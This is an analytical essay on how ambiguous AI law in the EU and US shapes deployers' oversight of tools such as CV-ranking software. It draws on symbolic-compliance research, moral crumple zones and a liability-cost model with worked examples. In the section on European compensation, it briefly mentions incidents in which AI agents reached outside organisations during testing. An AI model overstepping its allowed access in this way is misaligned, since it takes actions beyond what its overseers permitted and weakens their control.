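# How unclear law shapes the way organisations oversee the AI they use

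## What deployers are asked to do, and where the law is unclear

Employers, hospitals, banks and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score, rank or sort people, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require these organisations to oversee it. The rules often leave open which systems they cover, how much oversight is enough and who pays when a system causes harm. Some scholars expect organisations to respond with paperwork and token human reviewers, while others expect real care, since an organisation that is unsure what the law requires may do more than the minimum to avoid breaking it.

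Suppose a retail chain advertises a job and receives 600 applications. It has bought a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the records of past hires. A recruiter looks over the top twenty names on the ranked list and approves them for interview. An applicant who spent four years caring for a parent is ranked 410th, and nobody at the company reads that application.

The chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether it bought the system or built it. The software company is the *developer*, or the vendor when the subject is the sale. European law calls it the "provider". *Oversight* means whatever the deployer does to notice and correct the tool's errors: testing, monitoring, human review and the power to stop the tool. The recruiter's approval counts as oversight only if the recruiter had the time, information and authority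 to produce a different list.

### Forms of liability

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty for it. Its several forms encourage different kinds of behaviour.

Under negligence law, an organisation must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the organisation was careless and that this caused the loss. This is hard when, for example, neither a job applicant nor the recruiter knows why an AI system gave the applicant a low score. The court considers what a careful organisation would have done, so evidence of precautions helps the defendant.

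Under strict liability, anyone covered by the rule must pay for the harm even if they took every sensible precaution. Records of those precautions are then of little use in court, though the precautions still save money if they prevent harm.

Product liability falls mainly on those who make or import defective goods. In the European Union (EU), an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

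Regulatory penalties are fines that a public authority imposes for breaking a rule. The authority does not have to show that anyone was harmed, and the money goes to the state, so anyone who was harmed gains nothing from it directly.

Discrimination law matters at least as much in hiring. It can make an employer liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one sex or ethnic group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify the practice.

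### The European duties and their dates

The main European law is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III's list of such systems includes tools for recruitment and selection. *Article 14*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable those people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

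It also has to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars who examine why the Act names this bias, note that providers have a duty to enable awareness of it. This is a modest demand, because a recruiter can know all about automation bias and still approve the list.

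*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets out the deployer's duties. The retail chain would have to follow the vendor's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It would also have to monitor the tool, keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. If the chain had reason to think that the tool presented a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

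None of these high-risk duties applies to the chain yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to the chain.

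The omnibus also softened a duty already in force. Deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judged the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

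### Who compensates the injured in Europe

The AI Act gives the rejected applicant no claim for damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier, including those based on poor oversight. If a claimant proved that a deployer had ignored the instructions for use or failed to monitor the system, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that this failure caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so national negligence law, which differs from country to country, still governs such claims.

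Some members of the European Parliament want to reopen the matter. In the October 2026 podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with one of them, Brando Benifei. A run of incidents in which AI agents had reached outside organisations during testing prompted the discussion. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has maintained that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

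Europe does have a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it lets courts presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover the lost chance of a job, and discrimination alone does not trigger liability. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software may therefore have a claim against the manufacturer, but the applicant at number 410 has none. The directive can also apply to a deployer that substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control.

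### Four kinds of ambiguity

An organisation may be unsure what these rules cover, what standard they set, how they divide duties between developer and deployer, or how they will be enforced. It may be unsure about one of these and clear about the others.

Scope is the question of whether the law covers a given system. It fairly clearly covers the retail chain's tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override the rankings. The Commission classes that software, which closely resembles the chain's tool, as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) quotes the draft as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

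The law is less clear about more modest tools. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that improve work a human has already completed, provided they do not profile people. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note for employers, explains that the human's role can count as evidence that a system's task is this limited. A recruiter's involvement therefore does not exempt a tool by itself, but it may help to show that the tool qualifies for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines are also still a draft and will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, still expects authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, and advises any organisation that departs from it to have its reasons documented.

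A transitional rule makes scope even harder to judge. If a vendor first put a given type and model of system on the market before the new start date, the high-risk duties apply to that system only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities that use such systems must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline. When a vendor retrains its software every few months, it is hard to tell which update counts as a significant change. Awkwardly, a vendor that redesigns an old tool to make it fairer may bring it under the full set of duties, which it would have avoided by leaving the tool alone.

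Even where the law applies, it is unclear how much oversight is enough. Article 26 requires "necessary" competence and support, but does not specify how many minutes a recruiter should spend on each application or how often a competent reviewer should disagree with the ranking. It expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The Commission has not yet issued its guidelines on deployers' duties.

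Technical standards were supposed to clarify some of this. A system that conforms to a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, traces the delays. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the texts in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for providers, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Even a complete set would mostly address how vendors build systems, and would leave unclear much of what a recruiter using one has to do.

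The legal scholar Andrej Savin argues that European policymakers pass legal uncertainty on to companies and that the law is "strategically ambiguous". He is cited in IFOW's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), an article by a trade-union representative on one of the standards committees. But the standards may simply have been hard to write, which would explain the missed deadlines equally well. Either way, companies have to decide what to do before anyone tells them what would be enough.

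Allocation concerns whether the developer or the deployer carries a duty. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's much heavier obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns another system to a high-risk purpose. If the retail chain replaced its hiring tool with a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, its role would depend on how the vendor presents the chatbot. If the vendor has consistently excluded hiring from the chatbot's uses, the chain has changed the purpose and becomes the provider. If the vendor advertises the chatbot as fit for almost anything, the draft guidelines treat hiring as part of its intended purpose, so the vendor is the provider and the chain is only a deployer. Terms of service that forbid high-risk uses do not settle the question when the vendor's advertising promotes them, so the chain has to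 check the advertising as well to learn its own legal position.

Article 25, as amended by the omnibus, obliges the original vendor to help an organisation that has become a provider by supplying documentation, technical access and a list of known failure modes (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The vendor has no such obligation if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a notice could end up with all of a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to meet them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article. Contracts can also change who pays for a mistake, and American courts have begun to consider when a vendor is liable for its customers' hiring decisions.

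It is also unclear whether anyone will check that deployers comply. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Standard Intelligence, another compliance vendor. The size of the fine matters little without an authority to impose it, and the European Union said one reason for the postponement was that national authorities were set up late. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, and deployers within the same corporate group as the developer. An ordinary employer such as the retail chain answers to a national authority, and nobody knows how active that authority will be in 2028.

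### The American mix

In the United States no general federal statute governs AI in hiring, so deployers face a mixture of older law and newer state and local rules. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to an employer's selection methods whether a person or a program carries them out. If a method screens out one group disproportionately, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. State courts apply their own law of negligence and product liability. New York City, California and Colorado have written rules for automated decisions, which differ in how much a human must contribute to a decision before the rules no longer apply. Enforcement is also uncertain. A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on disproportionate effects alone, but private claimants can still bring them. A company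 that recruits nationally may therefore know its duties in one city but be unsure of them in the next state, while being exposed to a federal lawsuit in both.

### How deployers can respond

An employer in this position can keep written records, involve a person in the process, or spend money on making the tool safer. It can also avoid the problem by carrying on as before or giving up the tool. The table shows how each course would look to a regulator, researcher or journalist.

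| Response | What the deployer does | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive documentation | Makes records mainly to protect itself in a later dispute | Policies, vendor certificates and signed assessments, with no change to the tool or its use afterwards |
| Nominal human | Places a person in the process who lacks the time, information or authority to change the result | A named reviewer, seconds spent on each file, almost no reversals |
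| Safety investment | Spends money to lower the rate or severity of harm | Tests followed by changes to the tool, paid hours for review, reversals that stand, fewer wrongful rejections |
| Doing nothing | Uses the tool as before | No list of AI systems in use, no notice to applicants, nobody responsible for oversight |
| Giving up the tool | Returns to manual selection or switches off the ranking | A cancelled contract, recruiters reading applications again |

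Most of these signs are weaker evidence than they seem. Records are the clearest example, because Article 26 requires logs and a careful employer will keep plenty of records anyway. A record is defensive when nobody acts on it, as when an assessment finds that a tool scores career breaks harshly and a manager signs it but leaves the scoring unchanged. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has published advice that deployers need an approved written rationale for a system's classification, without which the decision "is not strong enough to defend". This wording anticipates a dispute, although writing the rationale may also make someone think about the system properly for the first time.

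The same advice describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume it is enough. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a survey finding, so it doesn't show how common the habit is. A chart shows who the reviewer is, but not whether that person has ever sent a list back or what happened when they did.

Reversal rates are a more relevant measure, but they can also mislead. A recruiter who approves 99 lists in 100 may not be paying attention, or may be using a very good tool. To tell the two apart, someone has to add known errors to the recruiter's queue and count how many the recruiter catches, or compare the quality of decisions made with and without the review. Outsiders can rarely do either, because the deployer and the vendor hold the logs.

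Giving up a tool is the hardest response to classify, because the public sees only that a contract ended, whatever the reason. If the retail chain withdrew its tool because tests showed that it ranked qualified carers too low, that was a safety investment. If its lawyers cancelled the contract without looking at the tool's performance, the chain reduced its legal exposure, but applicants may be better or worse off, depending on how well its recruiters judge CVs without the tool.

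## The view that unclear law produces symbolic compliance

The most developed case for expecting paperwork and token reviewers comes from research on American civil rights law. From 1990 onwards, the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the federal ban on job discrimination, and *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) combined her findings into a single theory. Virtually every company had an antidiscrimination policy, yet women and minorities still held few senior jobs and tended to earn less. Edelman explained this by arguing that many of the policies were *symbolic compliance*, meaning that employers had adopted the visible forms of obeying the law without changing the conduct it targets.

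### How employers come to define the law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress did not clearly define discrimination or explicitly require employers to set up any particular office, policy or procedure, so an employer who wanted to obey the law in 1965 had to guess how to meet its goal.

Personnel managers, consultants and employment lawyers guessed at what the law required. They recommended arrangements that resembled a small legal system, such as written rules, an equal opportunity office and a complaints procedure. These were easy for outsiders to see and left managers largely free to hire and promote as before. The specialists also had a reason to make lawsuits look likely, because the threat made their services more valuable. In *Professional Construction of Law* (1992), Edelman, Steven Abraham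 and Howard Erlanger compared what personnel and legal journals told employers about wrongful dismissal claims with what the courts were deciding, and found that the journals had greatly exaggerated the danger.

The recommended structures then spread. Once large employers had a grievance procedure, a company without one looked careless, and it could copy a competitor's procedure without knowing whether anyone had won a grievance under it. These structures often had little connection with everyday decisions. An equal opportunity officer, for example, might have no authority to reverse a manager's choice. Managers also treated complaints of racism as personality conflicts and redefined the law's aim of equal treatment as "diversity", which could include diversity of dress.

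In the last step, courts adopt employers' view of what counts as compliance. An employer's lawyer points to the grievance procedure, and the judge, who may have run an organisation or represented large ones, takes it as a sign that the employer treats people fairly. Employees and their lawyers may come to believe the same and decide not to sue. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that a law intended to control organisations takes part of its content from them. Consultants may have been wrong when they first said that a grievance procedure protects an employer in court, but the claim becomes true once judges believe it, and it is then rational for an employer to have even a useless procedure.

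Nobody in this account has to act in bad faith. The personnel manager, the consultant and the judge can all want less discrimination, but each may not check whether the procedure works because the others trust it. The same could happen at the retail chain with the CV-ranking tool. To help it meet its oversight duties under Article 26, a consultant might suggest a named reviewer, a training certificate and a log of approvals, and other retailers might copy the package. A few years later, an inspector deciding whether another retailer complied might ask to see its certificate and log.

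### The evidence from civil rights law

Edelman first studied how the structures spread. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices at 52 organisations using event-history analysis, which estimates how likely an organisation is to adopt a practice at each point in time. The civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and employers responded by giving staff formal due process rights beyond what those laws required. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) applied the same method to a national survey that asked 346 organisations when they had created equal opportunity offices and antidiscrimination rules. Public bodies and organisations with close ties to government tended to act earlier, as one would expect if employers were responding to public scrutiny.

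These surveys give good evidence that visible structures spread after the law changed, and that exposure to public opinion sped up their spread. They give much less evidence about whether the structures were only symbolic, because the date on which a company opened an equal opportunity office doesn't show what its staff did afterwards.

*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), by Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, examined what the professional personnel literature promised employers about grievance procedures, when organisations in the employer survey adopted them, and how federal judges treated them in their decisions. Personnel writers promoted the procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given them much reason to. The courts later moved towards the same position, though some judges still held employers with procedures liable.

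The Supreme Court's decisions on sexual harassment gave employers' internal procedures increasing legal weight. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Court rejected the argument that a policy and a grievance procedure automatically protected the employer, but suggested that a better procedure would have made a stronger defence. In 1998, it created a defence based partly on such procedures in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer can now escape liability for some harassment by supervisors if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

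This order of events fits the theory, but the personnel writers may have foreseen the change without causing it, since good lawyers try to predict how courts will rule. The judges also had their own reason to favour internal complaints, which can stop harassment sooner than a lawsuit can.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) measured how judges reasoned in a sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the first 35 years after the 1964 Act. As grievance procedures, evaluation systems and similar structures became more common among employers, judges increasingly treated them as relevant and deferred to them. They were especially likely to defer when they had to infer an employer's intentions, which nobody can observe directly. They deferred more in those cases than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had expressly made complaint procedures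 relevant to harassment.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to ask whether deference affected who won. The sample was every fiftieth qualifying district and circuit court opinion in the legal database Westlaw, 1,024 in all. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how each judge treated 45 kinds of structure. They coded a judge as deferring only if the judge used a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, and either never asked whether it was adequate or overlooked strong evidence that it was not. A case did not count as deference if the judge looked even minimally at how the structure worked.

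Two of the cases illustrate the definition. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeal court counted a dismissed employee's failure to use the company's grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court also accepted that he had lost his job in a general reduction of the workforce, although no one else had lost theirs. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's policy required a woman to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged the first defect but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

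Other judges did examine how employers applied their own rules. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), an employer defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its rule against employing relatives together. The court ruled for her after finding that the employer had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, that nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained, and that her promotion would not have broken it.

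The average opinion in the sample contained 0.40 structures to which the judge deferred, 0.22 that the judge examined and found adequate, and 0.20 that the judge examined and found inadequate. Judges therefore accepted nearly half of these structures without scrutiny and rejected almost half of those they examined. This rejection rate suggests that deference mattered, because a fair number of the unexamined structures would probably have failed an examination too.

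Employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. Krieger and colleagues estimated how a judge's deference affected those chances, holding constant the judge's politics, the employee's sex, race and occupation, the kind of claim, the stage of the case and the year. Employers were much more likely to win outright when the judge deferred, and the effect was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more.

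Controlling for the type of claim does not control for its strength. A judge who has already decided that an employee's case is weak may mention the company's policy only to complete the opinion. Deference to the policy would then be correlated with the employee losing but would not be the cause. The finding on liberal judges makes it less plausible that judges were looking for an excuse to side with employers, but liberal judges may also have cited policies in cases that were weak for other reasons. The sample also leaves out the many disputes that ended before a judge wrote an opinion. The researchers argue that their estimate therefore probably understates the harm to employees, because some lawyers will have discouraged clients from suing if they had never used the grievance procedure.

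### Privacy law and AI

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to build data protection into their systems but leaves them to decide what that involves. Waldman interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers. He described companies that responded to such duties with privacy officers, training courses, impact assessments and audit trails, while product designers largely ignored these measures. Some companies bought compliance software, so engineers at another firm had decided what the law required. Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021) also drew on internal company documents, and argued that even employees who cared about privacy ended up helping their employers collect more data.

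The companies Waldman studied closely fit the description of defensive documentation. An impact assessment that a team completes after designing a product can help the company in a later dispute but can do little for the product's users. Interviews can show how privacy staff spend their time, but they are a poor way to learn how much data a company would have collected without those staff. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan also interviewed privacy officers and reached the opposite conclusion, that open-ended law had given some officers real influence.

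In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Some prohibit or restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them assume people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, an assumption that experiments mostly contradict.

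Green also argues that requiring a human reviewer does more harm than wasting money, because it makes a flawed system acceptable. An agency can defend using an unreliable algorithm to advise an official on bail or benefits, even if it could not defend letting the algorithm decide. When critics object to errors, the agency tells them that a person makes the final decision. Responsibility also shifts from the managers who chose the system to the official who uses it.

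The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned in much this way in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A man had challenged a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, in deciding his sentence. The company kept the program's workings secret. The court allowed judges to use the score on condition that it did not determine the sentence and that they received written warnings about its limits. The court relied on the sentencing judge's freedom to disagree with the score, and did not require evidence that judges who receive such warnings disagree when they should.

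Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned oversight works, before submitting both to public review. Whether the existing policies do the harm Green describes depends on what agencies would do without them. If an agency would have abandoned the algorithm, the reviewer's presence has allowed a bad system into use. If it would have used the algorithm without any oversight, even a weak reviewer may be a small improvement. Green surveyed the text of the policies, so the survey can't show how often each of these happens.

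In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a human operator in a complex automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control. She named the idea after the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the operator's expense.

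One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. They received much of the blame, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information. Elish found a similar pattern after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. Public discussion focused on their mistakes.

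Combined with Edelman's theory, this means that an organisation can use a nominal human reviewer as evidence of compliance while the system appears to work, and as someone to blame when it fails. However, Elish chose the cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. An organisation can also remain legally liable even when the reviewer takes the moral blame. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, so the retail chain would still face the applicant's claim even if it dismissed the recruiter who approved a bad list. A reviewer protects the organisation more if they are an independent professional, such as a self-employed doctor, who can be liable separately.

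How well the civil rights findings apply to AI depends partly on what claimants have to prove. About 85% of the opinions in the American sample involved claims of deliberate discrimination, where judges had to infer an employer's motives from indirect evidence. Deference was most common in these cases. An applicant rejected by a ranking tool is more likely to argue that the tool disadvantages a group, whatever anyone intended, but only 13% of the opinions involved claims of this kind. If the applicant can obtain the tool's scores and outcomes, they are direct evidence, and a judge has less need to rely on the employer's policies.

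### Whether the structures stay symbolic

Some structures created for appearances acquire real power. Edelman already allowed for this in the 1992 article. A company that opens an equal opportunity office for show still has to staff it, and the staff may come to believe in the office's purpose and press for change. They also give employees someone to take complaints to.

Later research found that the effect of compliance measures depends on which ones an employer adopts. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined a survey of 708 private workplaces with the workforce figures those workplaces had reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002. They compared the share of women and Black people in management before and after an employer adopted each practice. Diversity training and diversity evaluations had little effect. Employers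 that made someone responsible for progress, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or dedicated staff, saw clearer gains, and training and evaluations also worked better in those workplaces. Employers that appoint a committee may differ in other ways from those that only run a course, but comparing each workplace with itself over time accounts for many of those differences.

The result is a problem for anyone who treats visible compliance as empty by definition. Krieger and colleagues accept it, and cite the same research as evidence that structures can work when they contain tangible goals that an organisation has to answer for. In *Working Law*, Edelman replied by distinguishing structures that are merely symbolic from those that are both symbolic and effective. Every antidiscrimination policy is symbolic in that it signals attention to the law, whether or not it has any effect.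 On this reading, Edelman's complaint was mainly about judges who never ask whether a policy is effective.

The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A researcher can call a grievance procedure symbolic and effective if it worked, or merely symbolic if it failed, so neither result counts against the theory. To be informative, the theory has to predict which structures will be merely symbolic. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast episode on Edelman's work, identifies the relevant conditions from the 1992 article: the law is ambiguous, regulates an organisation's procedures, and is weakly enforced.

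Those conditions occurred together in the civil rights case, which is the most serious problem for the claim that unclear law in particular causes symbolic compliance. All 346 employers in the national survey were subject to the same vague statute, so the survey could not compare them with employers under a precise one. Enforcement was also weak at first, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency responsible for Title VII, could not itself sue private employers until 1972. Symbolic compliance in those years may have come from the vague law or from the low risk of punishment, so a clearer law with the same weak agency might have produced much the same result.

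Edelman could fairly answer that ambiguity was never the theory's whole explanation, since weak enforcement was one of its conditions from the start. Edelman also took an interest in political explanations. The sociologist Robin Stryker stressed politics and institutions in her own work, while Edelman stressed culture. Stryker recalled that they wrote a handbook chapter in 2005 to combine their approaches, and privately called it "Explaining how Laurie and Robin can both be right." These answers support the theory as an account of what happened under American civil rights law, but lawmakers cannot tell from them whether clearer rules alone would help.

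Research on industrial accidents gives some reason to doubt that clearer law would prevent symbolic compliance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists symbolic compliance among the organisational hazards that precede disasters, along with constant rush and standards that are easy to game. It warns that people can come to perform risk management for its own sake, and it counts much current auditing and documentation of AI models among rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. It emphasises pressure to save money and time as the cause. According to the paper, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 aircraft and told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.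 Aviation is among the most closely regulated industries, so vague law probably does not explain what Boeing did.

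## The view that uncertain liability makes organisations more careful

Economists who study law treat liability as a price, so they expect a different response from the one Edelman described. If the retail chain's ranking tool wrongly rejects good applicants, the applicants bear most of the loss, and the chain has little financial reason to prevent it. Once the chain expects to pay for such losses, testing and review can save it money. Not knowing exactly what the law requires may lead the chain to leave a margin of safety, as a driver who is unsure of the speed limit may slow down.

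An organisation that only wants to keep its costs down would compare its options by their expected private cost:

*expected private cost = cost of care + (chance of being sued × chance of being found at fault × expected harm)*

Expected harm is the average harm an option would cause, with each possible outcome weighted by its likelihood. Many injured people never sue, and some of those who sue lose. If they all sued and won, the organisation would pay for all the harm it caused, and its cheapest option would also be the cheapest for society.

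### Too much care or too little

Much of the theory of uncertain standards goes back to John Calfee and Richard Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), which considers a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway earns more if it runs more trains or spends less on equipment that catches sparks, but the farmers then lose more crops. Let *x* be the level of risk the railway runs, B(*x*) the railway's benefit and L(*x*) the farmers' expected loss. At the best level for society, *x\**, a little more risk would add as much to the railway's benefit as to the farmers' expected loss, so B′(*x\**) = L′(*x\**).

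If everyone knows that the law permits risk only up to *x\**, the railway chooses *x\**. Taking less risk would give up profit for nothing, and taking more would mean having to compensate the farmers.

Now suppose that the railway has to choose before it knows where the court will draw the line. F(*x*) is the chance that the court will find *x* too risky, in which case the railway pays for the whole loss. Its expected gain is then B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*), and running slightly more risk than *x\** changes that gain at the rate

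[1 − F(*x\**)] L′(*x\**) − F′(*x\**) L(*x\**).

If the result is positive, the railway profits from taking too little care, and if it is negative, the railway profits from taking too much. The part before the minus sign comes from the chance of escaping liability, which lets the railway ignore some of the harm. The part after it arises because each precaution also lowers the chance that the railway will have to pay at all. The railway can therefore save the whole loss, which is more than the precaution itself prevents.

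Suppose that the farmers' expected loss at the best level of risk is €1,000, and that the court is equally likely to set the limit anywhere from half to one and a half times that level. At that level, the railway has a 50% chance of being liable. If it cuts its risk by a tenth, the expected loss falls to €900 and the chance of liability to 40%, so its expected damages drop from €500 to €360. The railway saves €140 in expected damages, while the farmers' expected loss falls by only €100. It will therefore be more careful than is worthwhile for society, even though the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

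The way courts calculate damages can reverse this result. If the railway paid only for the loss beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused, the same precaution would save it just €45, and it would take too little care. Courts sometimes use this rule when they know what loss would have happened anyway. An employer might benefit by showing that a proper review would also have rejected most of the claimants.

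Calfee and Craswell also found that too little care is more likely when the best level of risk is close to zero, because the damages at stake are small. Defendants who dislike risk tend to take more care. If the fine is the same regardless of the harm, extra care benefits them only when it lowers the chance of punishment.

The argument for extra care depends on the probability of being held liable, F(*x*), falling as the railway becomes safer. A court can check whether a locomotive had a spark arrester, but it will be harder to tell whether a recruiter gave a ranked list of candidates any thought.

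### A worked example

Suppose the retail chain has four options for overseeing its ranking tool. The figures are invented and given in thousands of euros a year.

| Option | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B. Paperwork and a nominal human | 10 | 98 | 108 |
| C. Real testing and review | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| D. Excessive precaution | 55 | 36 | 91 |

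C is best for society. B is worse than doing nothing, because the chain spends 10 to prevent 2 of harm. D costs 15 more than C but prevents only 4 more of harm.

The next table applies the formula to the chain's choice in five legal situations. It lists the chances of fault in the order A, B, C, D.

| Situation | Chance of suit | Chances of fault | A | B | C | D | Chain chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
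| Clear standard that only C and D meet | 0.6 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 60 | 68.8 | 40 | 55 | C |
| Vague standard, court looks at paperwork | 0.6 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 54 | 27.6 | 44.8 | 57.2 | B |
| Vague standard, court can see practice | 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 54 | 62.9 | 44.8 | 57.2 | C |
| Same court, but few people sue | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 9 | 18.8 | 40.8 | 55.4 | A |
| Certain suit and a harsh court | 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 90 | 98.2 | 60 | 58.6 | D |

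When the court looks at paperwork, B costs the chain 10 + (0.6 × 0.3 × 98) = 27.6. The chain wins most of its cases because it has policies and a named reviewer, so it has no reason to pay for a real review. If the court can see how the review worked in practice, the chain loses as often with B as with A, so it chooses C. The law could be equally vague in both situations. With these figures, C becomes cheaper than B once the court finds the chain at fault under B more than about 59% of the time.

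When only one harm in ten leads to a lawsuit, the chain does best by doing nothing (A). A clearer law would not help, because under the clear standard A would cost 10 and C would cost 40. When the court can see practice, the chance of a lawsuit has to reach about 49% before C costs less than A.

Under strict liability, the chain could still gain when harm doesn't lead to a lawsuit. If the chance of a lawsuit were 60%, A would cost the chain 60 and C would cost it 64. C costs less under the clear fault-based standard because the chain pays nothing for the harm that remains.

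Lawmakers could instead raise the damages. Economists traditionally recommend setting damages at the harm divided by the chance that the defendant has to pay. In the paperwork situation, a chain that chose C would pay for 12% of the harm, so courts would multiply damages by about 8.3. That would push the chain past C to D, because D would cost it 73 and C would cost it 80. Tripling the damages would be enough to make C cheapest, at 54.4. Calfee and Craswell proved more generally that the traditional multiplier is too large when the defendant pays for the whole loss and extra care lowers the chance of liability. Sometimes courts should reduce damages. For example, if the harsh court awarded a fifth less, the chain would switch from D to C.

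In these examples the chain's choice depends on how often harm leads to a lawsuit and on whether the court can tell B from C. Nobody has good estimates of either for hiring tools, though researchers have begun studying how mock jurors judge radiologists who use AI. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, unless insurers charge careless deployers more.

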